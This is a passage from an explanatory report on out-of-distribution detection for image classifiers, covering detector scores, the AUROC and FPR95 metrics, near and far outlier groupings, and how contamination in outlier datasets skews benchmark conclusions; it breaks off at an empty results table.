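# How the Choice of Outlier Datasets Shapes Conclusions in Out-of-Distribution Detection Research

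## What is an out-of-distribution detector, and how is it tested?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a program that runs alongside a trained machine-learning model and flags inputs that differ from the kind of data the model learned from. Most research on these detectors concerns image classifiers. The standard large example is a classifier for ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, including sea lion. The classifier can only answer with one of those 1,000 class names. Given a photograph of a northern elephant seal, which belongs to none of the classes, it still picks a name, quite possibly "sea lion", and may assign it high confidence. A detector should flag the seal but not real sea lions. When an input is flagged, the system can ask a human, move to a safe state or decline to answer (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023, *In or Out?*).

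Photographs of the 1,000 classes are in-distribution (ID). The elephant seal is an OOD input, or outlier.

The task got its name from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). Earlier work on anomalies in deep classifiers often had poor or proprietary data, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), so Hendrycks and Gimpel relabelled existing datasets as outliers. For instance, they tested a classifier for ten kinds of object on photographs of scenes. They also gave random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, which classified it as a digit with an average confidence of 91%. Real digits tended to get even higher confidence, so ranking inputs by confidence separated digits from noise fairly well. Researchers still compare new detectors with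 that ranking, and they still mostly borrow their outliers from datasets collected for other purposes.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of shift

A detector computes an anomaly score $s(x)$ for each input $x$ and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. Many papers use the opposite sign, so that ID inputs get high scores, but in all the formulas below a higher score means "more anomalous". Developers usually set $\lambda$ using only ID data, so that a fixed share of ID inputs, typically 95%, is not flagged.

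New data can differ from the training data in two ways, which *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines formally. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images $P(x)$ changes but the right label for a given image, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. For example, a sea lion that is blurred or drawn in charcoal should still be labeled a sea lion. Under semantic shift, none of the classes in the test data are among the training classes, as with the elephant seal.

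Sources disagree about whether a detector should flag the charcoal sea lion. *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark suite (a fixed set of tests with common rules), says it should not, because a person sorting dogs from cars would not mark a blurry dog as unknown (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023). *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes, counts dogs that look very different from the training dogs as OOD, including breeds missing from the training data (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026). Each position is reasonable for some systems, but a detector that does well under one can do badly under the other.

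The boundary between semantic and covariate shift is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Yang and colleagues give the example of a classifier for dogs and vehicles. A cat belongs to a new class, which suggests a semantic shift. But the network may have learned to distinguish animals from vehicles, in which case the cat is an unusual-looking example of an existing class.

### Detectors that read the classifier's outputs

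A classifier works in stages. Its layers turn the image into a list of numbers, the features $h(x)$, which are the activations of the last layer before the output (the penultimate layer). A linear step turns the features into one number per class, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_{1000}(x)$. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

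Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), takes the probability of the top class. As an anomaly score it is

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x).$$

An early refinement, ODIN, flattens the probabilities by dividing the logits by a constant and slightly changes the image before computing the same quantity.

The maximum logit skips the softmax: $s_{\text{logit}}(x) = -\max_k f_k(x)$. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed, pools all the logits:

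$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

Outliers tend to have higher energy. This version sets the general formula's temperature constant to 1. Energy is closely related to the maximum logit. With 1,000 classes, $-E(x)$ always lies between the largest logit and that logit plus $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$.

The difference from MSP is larger. Taking the logarithm of the top probability gives

$$\log \max_k p_k(x) = E(x) + \max_k f_k(x),$$

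so MSP keeps only the gap between the top logit and the rest and throws away their overall level. Add 5 to every logit and MSP does not move, while the energy falls by 5. Liu and colleagues show what that can cost with one ordinary photograph and one picture of a house number. The classifier's top probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, almost a tie; the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

They also argue that energy tracks how likely an input is under the training distribution, since training lowers the energy of the training data. That argument seems weaker than the example. Adding the same number to all of an image's logits leaves the usual training loss unchanged too, so the loss alone does not determine the overall level of the logits, which energy measures. Trained networks do tend to give outliers lower logits, but this is an observed pattern and might not hold for some outliers.

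### Detectors that read its features

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, went back a stage. An input can lie far from all the training data and still fall deep on one side of a decision boundary, which makes the classifier confident about it. Their detector therefore measures distance in feature space. It computes the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes together, then takes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

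$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c \, (h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales the distance so that a departure of a given size counts for more along directions in which training images vary less. The original method also perturbs the input and combines several layers, but many later comparisons use only the penultimate layer.

This formula treats each class as a Gaussian cloud, all with the same shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the features of a trained network and found that they were not normally distributed. Their k-nearest-neighbours (KNN) detector drops the assumption. It scales every feature vector to length one, $z = h/\lVert h \rVert$, and uses the distance from the new input to its $k$-th closest training example:

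$$s_{\text{KNN}}(x) = \lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for a ten-class problem and $k = 200$ for one with a hundred classes.

Neither family uses all the available information. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) observes that distance in feature space ignores the weights that tie features to particular classes, whereas logits miss any change in the features that the linear output step cancels. A ResNet-50, a common network for ImageNet, has 2,048 features and 1,000 logits, so its features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit.

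Three other detectors common in benchmark results combine the two sources. ViM measures how much of an input's features lies outside the main directions of variation in the training features, rescales that amount to the size of a typical logit, and adds the energy. *ReAct* (2021) caps unusually large penultimate-layer activations at a limit taken from ID data, such as the 90th percentile, and then applies an ordinary score like energy. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues' *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced ASH, which deletes most of the activations in a late layer (90%, for example) and simplifies or lightly adjusts the rest before scoring.

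### New classes or mistakes

So far, the detector's job has been to flag inputs from unfamiliar classes. Yang and colleagues call this new-class detection and contrast it with failure detection, where the detector should flag any input the classifier gets wrong. The detector should flag the elephant seal in both cases, since none of the 1,000 names is right for it. It should flag a misclassified sea lion only under failure detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already treated errors and outliers as two separate problems, and MSP helped with both.

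Yang and colleagues report that studies of failure detection, the task of finding a classifier's mistakes, agree that no modern detector beats MSP at it. The formulas suggest part of the reason. Suppose two classes both get a logit of 10 and all others are negligible. The top probability is then 0.5, so MSP treats the image as suspect. The energy is −10.7, lower than the −10 of an image with only one logit of 10, so the energy score ranks the ambiguous image as the more normal of the two. That ranking may be harmless or even useful for finding new classes, but a detector meant to find mistakes should rank the ambiguous image as more suspect.

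### AUROC and FPR95, worked by hand

Researchers test a detector by running it on a set of outliers and on ID images that the classifier did not train on, then comparing the two groups of scores. The ten scores below are invented, and a higher score means a more anomalous image.

| Group | Scores |
|---|---|
| ID images | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 |
| Outliers | 0.15, 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 |

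AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a random outlier gets a higher anomaly score than a random ID image. Five outliers and five ID images make 25 pairs. The outlier that scored 0.15 outranks two ID images, the one that scored 0.50 outranks four, and each of the other three outranks all five. The outlier therefore ranks higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

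FPR95 is the share of outliers that a detector wrongly accepts at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. With only five ID images the threshold has to accept them all, so it sits at 0.60. Two of the five outliers, at 0.15 and 0.50, slip under it, and FPR95 is 40%. Low is good. (On the 45,000 ID images in OpenOOD's ImageNet test the threshold leaves 2,250 above it.)

AUROC depends on the whole ranking, whereas FPR95 depends on the few ID images that look strangest to the detector. Moving the ID image at 0.60 up to 0.85 lowers AUROC from 84% to 76% but doubles FPR95 to 80%. One metric can even improve while the other gets worse. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with the energy score on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using images of house numbers as outliers, FPR95 improved from 48.49% to 35.59% while AUROC fell from 91.89% to 90.96%.

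If we restore the original scores and drop the outliers at 0.15 and 0.50, AUROC becomes 100% and FPR95 becomes 0%, even though the detector, the classifier and the ID images are the same as before.

Papers differ on which class is "positive", and this changes what a "false positive" is. Liu and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all treat ID as positive, which gives the definition of FPR95 above, and this report uses that definition throughout. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so their version is the share of ID images the detector flags when it catches 95% of outliers. In the example, the detector would have to flag every image scoring 0.15 or higher, including three of the five ID images, so the result would be 60% instead of 40%. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, use this second quantity but call it FNR@95. Lee and colleagues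 instead report the share of outliers caught when 95% of ID images pass, so their 90.9% on one test is an FPR95 of 9.1%. AUROC is the same under either convention, because swapping the classes and reversing the scores doesn't change which pairs are ranked correctly.

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common outliers are. This is convenient in a benchmark, where the proportion of outliers is arbitrary, but a drawback in deployment, where outliers may be very rare.

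### Why somebody has to choose the outliers

The ID half of a test is easy to fill, because photographs held back from ImageNet are a fair sample of the same collection. The out-of-distribution half has no such source. It can include anything outside the 1,000 classes, such as elephant seals, X-rays, screenshots and television static, and nobody can say in what proportions these should appear. Valdenegro-Toro calls the set of unknown classes unbounded, and *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced ODIN, makes the same point about the number of possible outliers.

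Zhang and colleagues define a distribution as OOD, roughly, if nearly all its probability lies where the ID distribution has almost none. Countless distributions meet this definition, and it gives no reason to prefer one over another. When Bitterwolf and colleagues built their own outlier dataset, NINCO, they accepted that there is no way to sample at random from the concepts a classifier might encounter, and instead picked classes for difficulty and variety.

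A benchmark result is therefore an average over the outlier datasets that researchers chose, and that choice matters even within a single paper. On Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier, MSP had an AUROC of 99% against one kind of random noise and 85% against letters in printed typefaces. Sun and colleagues compared Mahalanobis distance with KNN on one CIFAR-10 classifier. When the outliers were house numbers, Mahalanobis distance did better, with an FPR95 of 9.24% against KNN's 27.97% (lower is better). When they were photographs of places, KNN did better by a wider margin, with 47.84% against 83.50%.

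The smallest unit of a test is an ID-OOD pair, which consists of one in-distribution (ID) dataset and one outlier dataset. Most pairs in the literature use CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset for small images, or ImageNet-1K for large images.

| Dataset | What it holds |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny colour photographs (32 × 32 pixels) in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck; ID data, or outliers for CIFAR-100 |
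| CIFAR-100 | The same kind of photograph, from the same source, in 100 other classes; ID data, or outliers for CIFAR-10 |
| SVHN | Digits from photographs of house numbers |
| Tiny ImageNet | Shrunken ImageNet photographs in 200 classes |
| LSUN | Photographs of scenes, cropped or resized for small-image tests |
| iNaturalist | In ImageNet tests, 10,000 photographs of 110 plant species |
| SUN | Photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes; the full collection has 397 scene types |
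| Places | Photographs of environments; the version for ImageNet has 9,822 images in 50 classes |
| Textures | 5,640 close-ups and objects that show one of 47 patterns, such as stripes |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 varied photographs that annotators picked one by one from a large Flickr collection |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 images in 980 classes from the larger ImageNet-21K, which its makers selected by distance in a dictionary-like tree of concepts |
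| NINCO | 5,879 images in 64 classes, each of which Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected for ImageNet objects |

OpenOOD classifies its outlier datasets as near or far based on their similarity to the ID data or their difficulty. Several datasets in the table also contain objects from classes they should exclude, largely because their makers selected whole categories by name without looking at each image.

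Outlier datasets also differ in breadth. The iNaturalist images used here show plants and the Textures images show patterns, while OpenImage-O was drawn from photographs collected without a fixed list of tags. Wang and colleagues worried that a dataset with one central topic is easy to "hack", since a detector can do well on it by being good at one thing. When they ran nine detectors on the same ImageNet classifier, the best AUROC was 5.61 points above the average on OpenImage-O and 10.52 points above it on Textures.

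## What makes an outlier near or far?

For an ImageNet classifier, a fur seal is intuitively a near outlier and a handwritten digit is a far one. This distinction combines similarity and difficulty. The fur seal looks like a class the classifier has learned (sea lion), while the digit looks like none of them and should be easier to detect. Zhang and colleagues treat "near" as equivalent to "hard" and "far" as equivalent to "easy". Whether similar outliers are harder to detect is an empirical question, but some rules for sorting outlier datasets make it impossible to investigate.

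### Sorting by content or by class name

For the small-image tests in OpenOOD, Zhang and colleagues sorted datasets by what the pictures show. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both contain objects, so each is a near outlier dataset for the other, and Tiny ImageNet is near for both. The far group contains MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), Textures and Places365 (scenes). Zhang and colleagues expected these to be easier to detect because they differ from the CIFAR photographs in both meaning and low-level image statistics.

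This rule mixes differences in content with differences in source and appearance. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from a larger collection, Tiny Images, so they differ in little besides their classes. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 in content, source and appearance. If a detector does better on the far group, we can't tell from the score alone which of those differences it picked up.

The rule also gives one label to a whole dataset, a problem that Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) illustrate in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They gave a Places365 scene classifier two ImageNet photographs, from the classes "alp" and "mountain tent", and it classified them as "mountain" and "campsite". Under the usual practice both photographs are outliers, because they come from another dataset with other class names, yet most users would accept both classifications.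 The researchers therefore sorted the ImageNet classes one at a time into ID, near and far, according to how close their meanings are to the Places365 classes. Manual and automatic sorting produced benchmarks with different properties.

The Semantic Shift Benchmark, the source of SSB-hard, replaces such judgements with distances between concepts in WordNet, the tree from which ImageNet takes its classes, and comes in a hard and an easy version. Anyone can repeat the calculation, which is a real advantage over a judgement of content. But WordNet records how concepts relate, and this can differ from how their pictures look. Bitterwolf and colleagues point to "police dog", which is neither above nor below any other dog class in the tree, although most of its photographs show German shepherds, an ImageNet-1K class. (Many SSB-hard images contain ID objects, as the next section shows.)

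### Sorting by difficulty

For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues stopped using content to separate near outliers from far ones, because with 1,000 varied classes they found it hard to say which outlier labels were close to the ID labels. Instead, they grouped the outlier datasets by how well detectors performed on them. SSB-hard and NINCO became near, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O became far. They then noted that the AUROC gap between the groups is often large, and took this to mean that the groups differ in difficulty for all detectors.

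That argument is circular. SSB-hard is classed as near because detectors do badly on it, so its low scores can't also be evidence that near outliers are hard. The labels may well be right, but the support for them comes from how people built the datasets, not from the AUROC gap. SSB-hard's makers chose its classes by WordNet distance, and Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for challenging classes when they built NINCO.

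The claim about "all detectors" is not circular, because a particular detector could break the pattern, and RankFeat does. OpenOOD also includes ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of the test with the same outlier datasets in the same groups. On this version, RankFeat, which modifies the feature matrix before scoring, has an AUROC of 56.9% on the near group and a worse-than-chance 38.2% on the supposedly easy far group.

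Zhang and colleagues criticise a more thorough way of sorting by difficulty, proposed by Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv. This method scores ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K, with one classifier and one detector, then divides the images into groups from easy to hard for that combination. Zhang and colleagues object that the groups for MSP and for ASH would contain different images, so nobody could compare the two detectors fairly. The objection seems right, and it also applies, more weakly, to OpenOOD's own ImageNet groups, which are the same for everyone but still reflect the detectors and classifiers that its makers happened to run.

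### Measuring distance with another model

One way to avoid this circularity is to measure similarity with a model that is not part of the test. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) uses CLIP to compute four distances between an ID dataset and each outlier dataset. CLIP is a model that turns images and text into vectors, or embeddings, in a shared space.

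Two of these ignore the classes and compare the datasets as wholes. The Fréchet distance treats each dataset's embeddings as a Gaussian cloud with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and compares both:

$$d^2 = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The Kernel Inception Distance makes a similar comparison without assuming Gaussian distributions. The other two distances use the ID classes. One is the angle between outlier images and the nearest class average, and the other compares outlier images with text descriptions of the classes. K-means clustering then sorts datasets with similar results into near, mid and far groups.

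SVHN is in the mid group when the ID data is CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, although OpenOOD labels it as far for both. It is in the far group when the ID data is Tiny ImageNet. "Far" therefore describes a pair of datasets, and calling SVHN a far-OOD dataset is incomplete without naming the ID data.

The ordering of the datasets seems fairly solid, because three versions of CLIP ranked them similarly on three of the four distances, with rank correlations of at least 0.83. The fourth distance, which is based on text, varied so much between versions that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier never use it alone. The number of groups is less certain. They chose three groups using the silhouette score, which measures how cleanly clusters separate and has a maximum of 1, but the average score was only 0.46. On ImageNet, the same procedure produced two groups.

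The method also inherits CLIP's weaknesses. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier warn that the embeddings may blur fine distinctions, such as those between two models of aeroplane or two kinds of flower, and may miss small industrial defects like a scratched component. A near-OOD test would matter a lot in these cases. The classifier that the detector is supposed to protect may also represent two images as similar even when their CLIP embeddings are far apart.

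### Degrees of shift

All of these rules assume that someone has already decided which images are outliers. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare that decision to the Sorites paradox of when a heap of sand stops being a heap as grains are removed one at a time. One of their examples is "African bush elephant", which some benchmarks count as an outlier because the ImageNet-1K class is called "African elephant". They propose measuring how far each image has shifted instead of arguing about where the line falls.

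Their benchmark, IS-OOD (Incremental Shift OOD), measures semantic and covariate shift separately. It multiplies each CLIP embedding by a rotation matrix so that the first half of the result describes content and the second half describes appearance. Long and colleagues learn the matrix from text because text is easy to edit. For the phrases "a photo of a zebra", "a sketch of a zebra" and "a photo of a teapot", training pulls the two zebra phrases together relative to the teapot phrase in the content half, and the two photo phrases together relative to the sketch phrase in the appearance half. Since CLIP places matching images and text close to each other, the same matrix should also split image embeddings this way.

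The semantic shift of a test image $x$ is then its distance to the closest ID image in the content half:

$$D_{\text{sem}}(x) = \min_{x' \in \text{ID}} d\left(x_{\text{sem}}, x'_{\text{sem}}\right)$$

Covariate shift is measured the same way, using the appearance half. Long and colleagues divided ImageNet-21K into 64 subsets, combining eight levels of semantic shift with eight of covariate shift, and tested detectors on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K.

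For most detectors, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points between the lowest and highest semantic levels. MSP gained an average of 5.6 points per level and KNN 6.6. The exceptions were RankFeat, which gained only 0.8 points per level, and GradNorm, which scores an input by the size of a gradient in the network and gained 1.3. Long and colleagues suspect that these two respond to low-level features that CLIP does not capture. Covariate shift had a much smaller effect, changing AUROC by an average of at most 2.2 points per level, usually downward.

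They also generated a second set of images in a wider range of styles. Many detectors did better on these images as the covariate shift grew, apparently because a strong style such as papercut can make an image look anomalous by itself.

This is the best evidence so far that more distant outliers are easier to detect, because the grouping did not depend on the detectors. I would still discount the 40 points somewhat.

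The lowest semantic level contains images, such as those of the bush elephant, that arguably belong to an ID class. A detector that accepts them is marked wrong for a correct answer, so part of the rise in AUROC at higher levels comes from better labels. ImageNet-21K also consists mostly of ordinary photographs, and even its most distant level differs considerably from digits, static or a blank frame.

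### Is far really easier?

In OpenOOD's averages, MSP detects far outliers better than near ones on ImageNet-1K (AUROC of 85.2% against 76.0%) but worse on CIFAR-100 (77.8% against 80.3%). The energy score also does slightly worse on CIFAR-100's far group (79.8% against 80.9%), while ViM does better on it (81.7% against 75.0%). The CIFAR-100 groups are based on a judgement of content, so the assumption that far outliers are easier to detect could fail there, as it did for MSP and the energy score.

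*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) reports scores for individual datasets and adds an "extreme" group of unrelated images. For MSP on CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet was the easiest of OpenOOD's six outlier datasets, at 82.1%, and MNIST was the hardest, at 75.6%. Microscope images of tissue, from the extreme group, were harder still, at 71.6%.

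The pattern is more striking on ImageNet-1K. These are AUROC scores (%) for four detectors on the same vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches:

| Outliers | Group | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Near | 74.2 | 66.9 | 64.6 | 62.8 |
| NINCO | Near | 81.6 | 63.7 | 79.6 | 80.2 |
| iNaturalist | Far | 91.2 | 70.1 | 88.7 | 88.0 |
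| Textures | Far | 72.2 | 48.0 | 90.4 | 91.5 |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 86.9 | 70.1 | 87.2 | 87.9 |
| MNIST | Extreme | 42.8 | 16.8 | 97.2 | 98.2 |

For Mahalanobis distance and KNN, difficulty matches the near and far labels, with SSB-hard the hardest dataset and MNIST the easiest. For MSP and energy, MNIST is the hardest by a wide margin. Energy's AUROC on MNIST is 16.8%, which means that a handwritten digit gets a more normal energy score than an ImageNet photograph in about 83% of pairs. Textures, a far dataset, is also harder for MSP than either near dataset.

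A likely reason is that a classifier can give a confident answer for an image that lies far from all the training data, which is the problem that led Lee and colleagues to measure distance in feature space. The choice of classifier matters too. MSP's AUROC on MNIST was 42.8% with this transformer, 78.4% with a ResNet-50 and 90.3% with Swin-T, another transformer. Outlier datasets therefore have no single order of difficulty, because the order depends on both the detector and the network.

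Detectors that measure distance in feature space also miss some kinds of outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues published 17 "unit tests" alongside NINCO, each with 400 simple synthetic images, such as plain black, white or grey ones. A detector fails a test if its FPR95 exceeds 10%, and a good detector should fail none. They report the number of failures separately from the NINCO average so that good results elsewhere can't hide a serious failure.

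On a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, Mahalanobis distance and ViM accepted every black, white and grey image as ID, while MSP accepted none. A broken camera or a covered lens could easily produce such images. Pretraining the ConvNeXt on ImageNet-21K did not help with these three tests. On a vision transformer with the same pretraining, Mahalanobis distance rejected all the images, but ViM still accepted every white one and 46% of the grey ones. Mahalanobis distance, a variant called relative Mahalanobis distance, and ViM each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of 26 models.

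A method could do well on near outliers and still have these failures. Relative Mahalanobis distance was one of the most reliable methods on NINCO across models, but it did poorly on the unit tests.

A group label also hides large differences within a dataset. The best detector on NINCO, Mahalanobis distance on the pretrained transformer, still accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, often as sea lions, 91% of the cat-faced spiders, and 84% of the donuts, which the classifier tended to confuse with bagels. Models can learn to recognize near outliers like these. A transformer trained on the ImageNet-21K classes, which include fur seal, named the fur seals correctly 92% of the time.

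### How the usual datasets became usual

Recalcati and colleagues reviewed 63 papers from 2015 to 2021 and counted how many used each dataset in experiments. CIFAR-10 appeared in 87% of the papers, CIFAR-100 and SVHN in 57% each, and MNIST in 56%. Places365, which has over 1.8 million images of 365 kinds of scene, appeared in 17%. The datasets most often used as outliers were CIFAR-10 (39 papers), SVHN (34) and MNIST (29).

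Recalcati and colleagues attribute these choices largely to convenience. Small images allow quick experiments, established datasets are easy to obtain, and researchers need to compare a new detector with existing ones on the same data. These reasons have little to do with what a deployed classifier will encounter.

Zhang and colleagues, who reviewed more than 100 papers, emphasise how inconsistently researchers choose outlier datasets. The two reviews are compatible because researchers draw on a short list of familiar datasets but combine them differently from paper to paper, which makes results hard to compare even when the names look the same. Zhang and colleagues also found that most of the outlier datasets in the literature belong in their far group. They suggest that progress on near outliers has been slower partly because researchers designed and tested their detectors mainly on far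 ones.

The usual far tests eventually stopped separating good detectors from better ones. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) tested nine CLIP-based detectors in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*. With ImageNet-1K as ID data and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as outliers, all nine had an AUROC between 90.4% and 94.8%. On a pool of SSB-hard and NINCO, they ranged from 60.4% to 82.5%. This wider spread needs careful interpretation because SSB-hard, which has many contaminated images, supplies about 89% of the pool.

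Noda and colleagues' own benchmark, ImageNet-X, takes both its ID and outlier classes from ImageNet-1K. WordNet groups the 1,000 classes under 558 parent classes. Noda and colleagues split the classes under each parent between ID and outliers, then balanced the two sets so that each had 500 classes and 25,000 images. For example, a dalmatian is ID and a Great Pyrenees is an outlier. Because all the images come from one dataset, differences in source and style should have little effect. The nine detectors scored between 67.4% and 81.0%, and the top detector had not ranked first on either of the older tests.

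The outliers in this split are not all as near as the dog example suggests. With 1,000 classes under 558 parents, at least 116 parents must have only one class each, and those classes have no sibling to place on the other side. The split is also less practical for some detectors. One based on CLIP can take a new list of ID classes as text, but researchers would have to retrain an ordinary ImageNet classifier on the 500 ID classes because it has already trained on all 1,000.

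Noda and colleagues also split two datasets from real applications. For satellite photographs, they randomly chose 31 types of building or land use as ID classes, used the other 31 as outliers, and added covariate shift by including ID images from different years. The nine detectors scored between 51.4% and 56.4%, barely above chance. However, the models classified only about 20% to 40% of the ID images correctly, so they could not reliably tell the known classes apart, let alone recognise a new one.

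## How many of the test outliers are really in-distribution?

Tests of ImageNet detectors assume that the outlier images show none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked this by eye in about 400 random images from each commonly used outlier dataset, counting an object from these classes even if it was only in the background. In three of the datasets, more than half of the images contained one.

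| Dataset | Where its images come from | Images with an ID object |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 50 kinds of scene from Places365 | 59.5% |
| Species | 1,316 species from the nature site iNaturalist | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K classes far from the ID classes in WordNet | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K classes close to the ID classes in WordNet | 41.6% |
| COOD | ImageNet-21K, filtered by class | 38.2% |
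| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 1,000 random ImageNet-21K classes | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSet | 360 classes from an older version of ImageNet | 26.9% |
| Textures | Objects and close-ups showing 47 patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K images that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Flickr photographs that annotators picked one by one | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

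These shares are estimates from samples of 400 images, so chance alone can move a share near 50% by about five percentage points in either direction. Bitterwolf and colleagues also left out images they could not decide about, which made up at most 6.7% of a sample, in Places. Counting all of the unclear Places images as genuine outliers would only lower its in-distribution share to about 55.5%.

The two cleanest datasets are OpenImage-O and a collection of plants. For OpenImage-O, people looked at every image instead of choosing whole classes by name. The plant collection covers a subject that hardly appears in ImageNet-1K.

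### How ID objects get into an outlier dataset

Sometimes the classes themselves overlap, which Bitterwolf and colleagues call categorical contamination. Several of the 50 Places categories overlap with ImageNet-1K classes, although the researchers who picked them believed that ImageNet-1K contained none of them. Hayfields contain hay, cornfields contain corn, lagoons have shores (ImageNet has both "seashore" and "lakeshore"), and most of the underwater scenes show things like coral reefs and scuba divers, which are also ImageNet classes. The largest group in Species is fungi, which mostly coincides with the ImageNet class "mushroom".

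In incidental contamination, the outlier class is not an ID class, but a particular photograph also shows an ID object. For example, ImageNet-1K has no "striped" class, but the striped things in Textures are often zebras. A photograph of a table knife may include a plate, and one of the sky may include a plane. The ID object can be in the background or, like the zebra, fill the frame.

Removing overlapping classes doesn't solve the problem. The researchers who introduced ViM had already dropped four Textures classes, "bubbly", "honeycombed", "cobwebbed" and "spiralled", because ImageNet has matching classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues still found ID objects in 20% of the remaining images.

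ImageNet-21K is particularly problematic because its classes and those of ImageNet-1K come from different levels of the same WordNet tree. An ImageNet-21K class can be a narrower version of an ID class, such as "rainbow lorikeet" for "lorikeet", or a broader term that includes one. "Alley cat" has the same problem as "police dog", since the tree does not place it above or below the other cat classes. Choosing classes further away in the tree does little to prevent overlap, because SSB-easy, whose classes are supposed to be further from ImageNet-1K, has a higher share of ID objects than SSB-hard.

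ImageNet-O carries a different risk because it was designed to contain difficult outliers, chosen from images to which a classifier gave high confidence. A classifier can be confident because it has correctly recognised a class it was trained on, so this procedure may favour images mislabelled as outliers unless somebody removes them. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that building a clean and challenging dataset requires manual inspection, since an automatic filter would have to solve the same problem that the dataset is meant to test.

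The overlap can extend to individual files. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) verified that one photograph appears in both Places and ImageNet, though a single duplicate doesn't show how common duplicates are. They also measured each image's maximum cosine similarity and set a threshold that 95% of ImageNet images pass. Between 93.7% and 99.3% of the images in the traditional outlier datasets passed it too. They don't treat these pass rates as estimates of contamination, and the rates can't be, because the traditional datasets include iNaturalist, where only 2.5% of the images contained an ID object.

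### Why a better classifier can get a worse score

Contamination tends to penalise detectors that run on better classifiers, which makes it a bigger problem than if it lowered every detector's score by the same amount. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with a vision transformer and a weaker ResNet-50, both using MSP. Both networks accept 95% of ID images at a top-probability threshold of 38%.

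One test photograph shows a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. Flying foxes are not an ImageNet class, but oranges are. The transformer predicted "orange" with a probability above the threshold, so the detector accepted the image and the benchmark recorded an error. The ResNet-50 wrongly predicted "squirrel monkey", but with a probability below the threshold, so the detector rejected the image and the benchmark recorded a success. The same thing happened with a photograph of an empty desert road, where only the transformer identified a pole at the roadside.

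*COSTARR* (2025), which introduces a detector of that name, gives independent evidence of the same effect. It examines the Places images that COSTARR would accept as in-distribution but another method, PostMax, would reject. The benchmark counts all of these acceptances as errors, yet every image had a clear visual overlap with ImageNet's training images. The same was true of nearly every such image in SUN, which Bitterwolf and colleagues had not inspected. Because these are only the images on which the two detectors disagree, they can't be used to estimate how much of SUN contains ID objects, but they do show that the measured gap between the two methods came almost entirely from doubtful labels.

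Bitterwolf and colleagues then removed the images with ID objects, along with the unclear ones, and tested again. These are the FPR95 results (%, lower is better) for a vision transformer with ImageNet-21K pretraining:

| Dataset | MSP, all images | MSP, cleaned | Mahalanobis, all images | Mahalanobis, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
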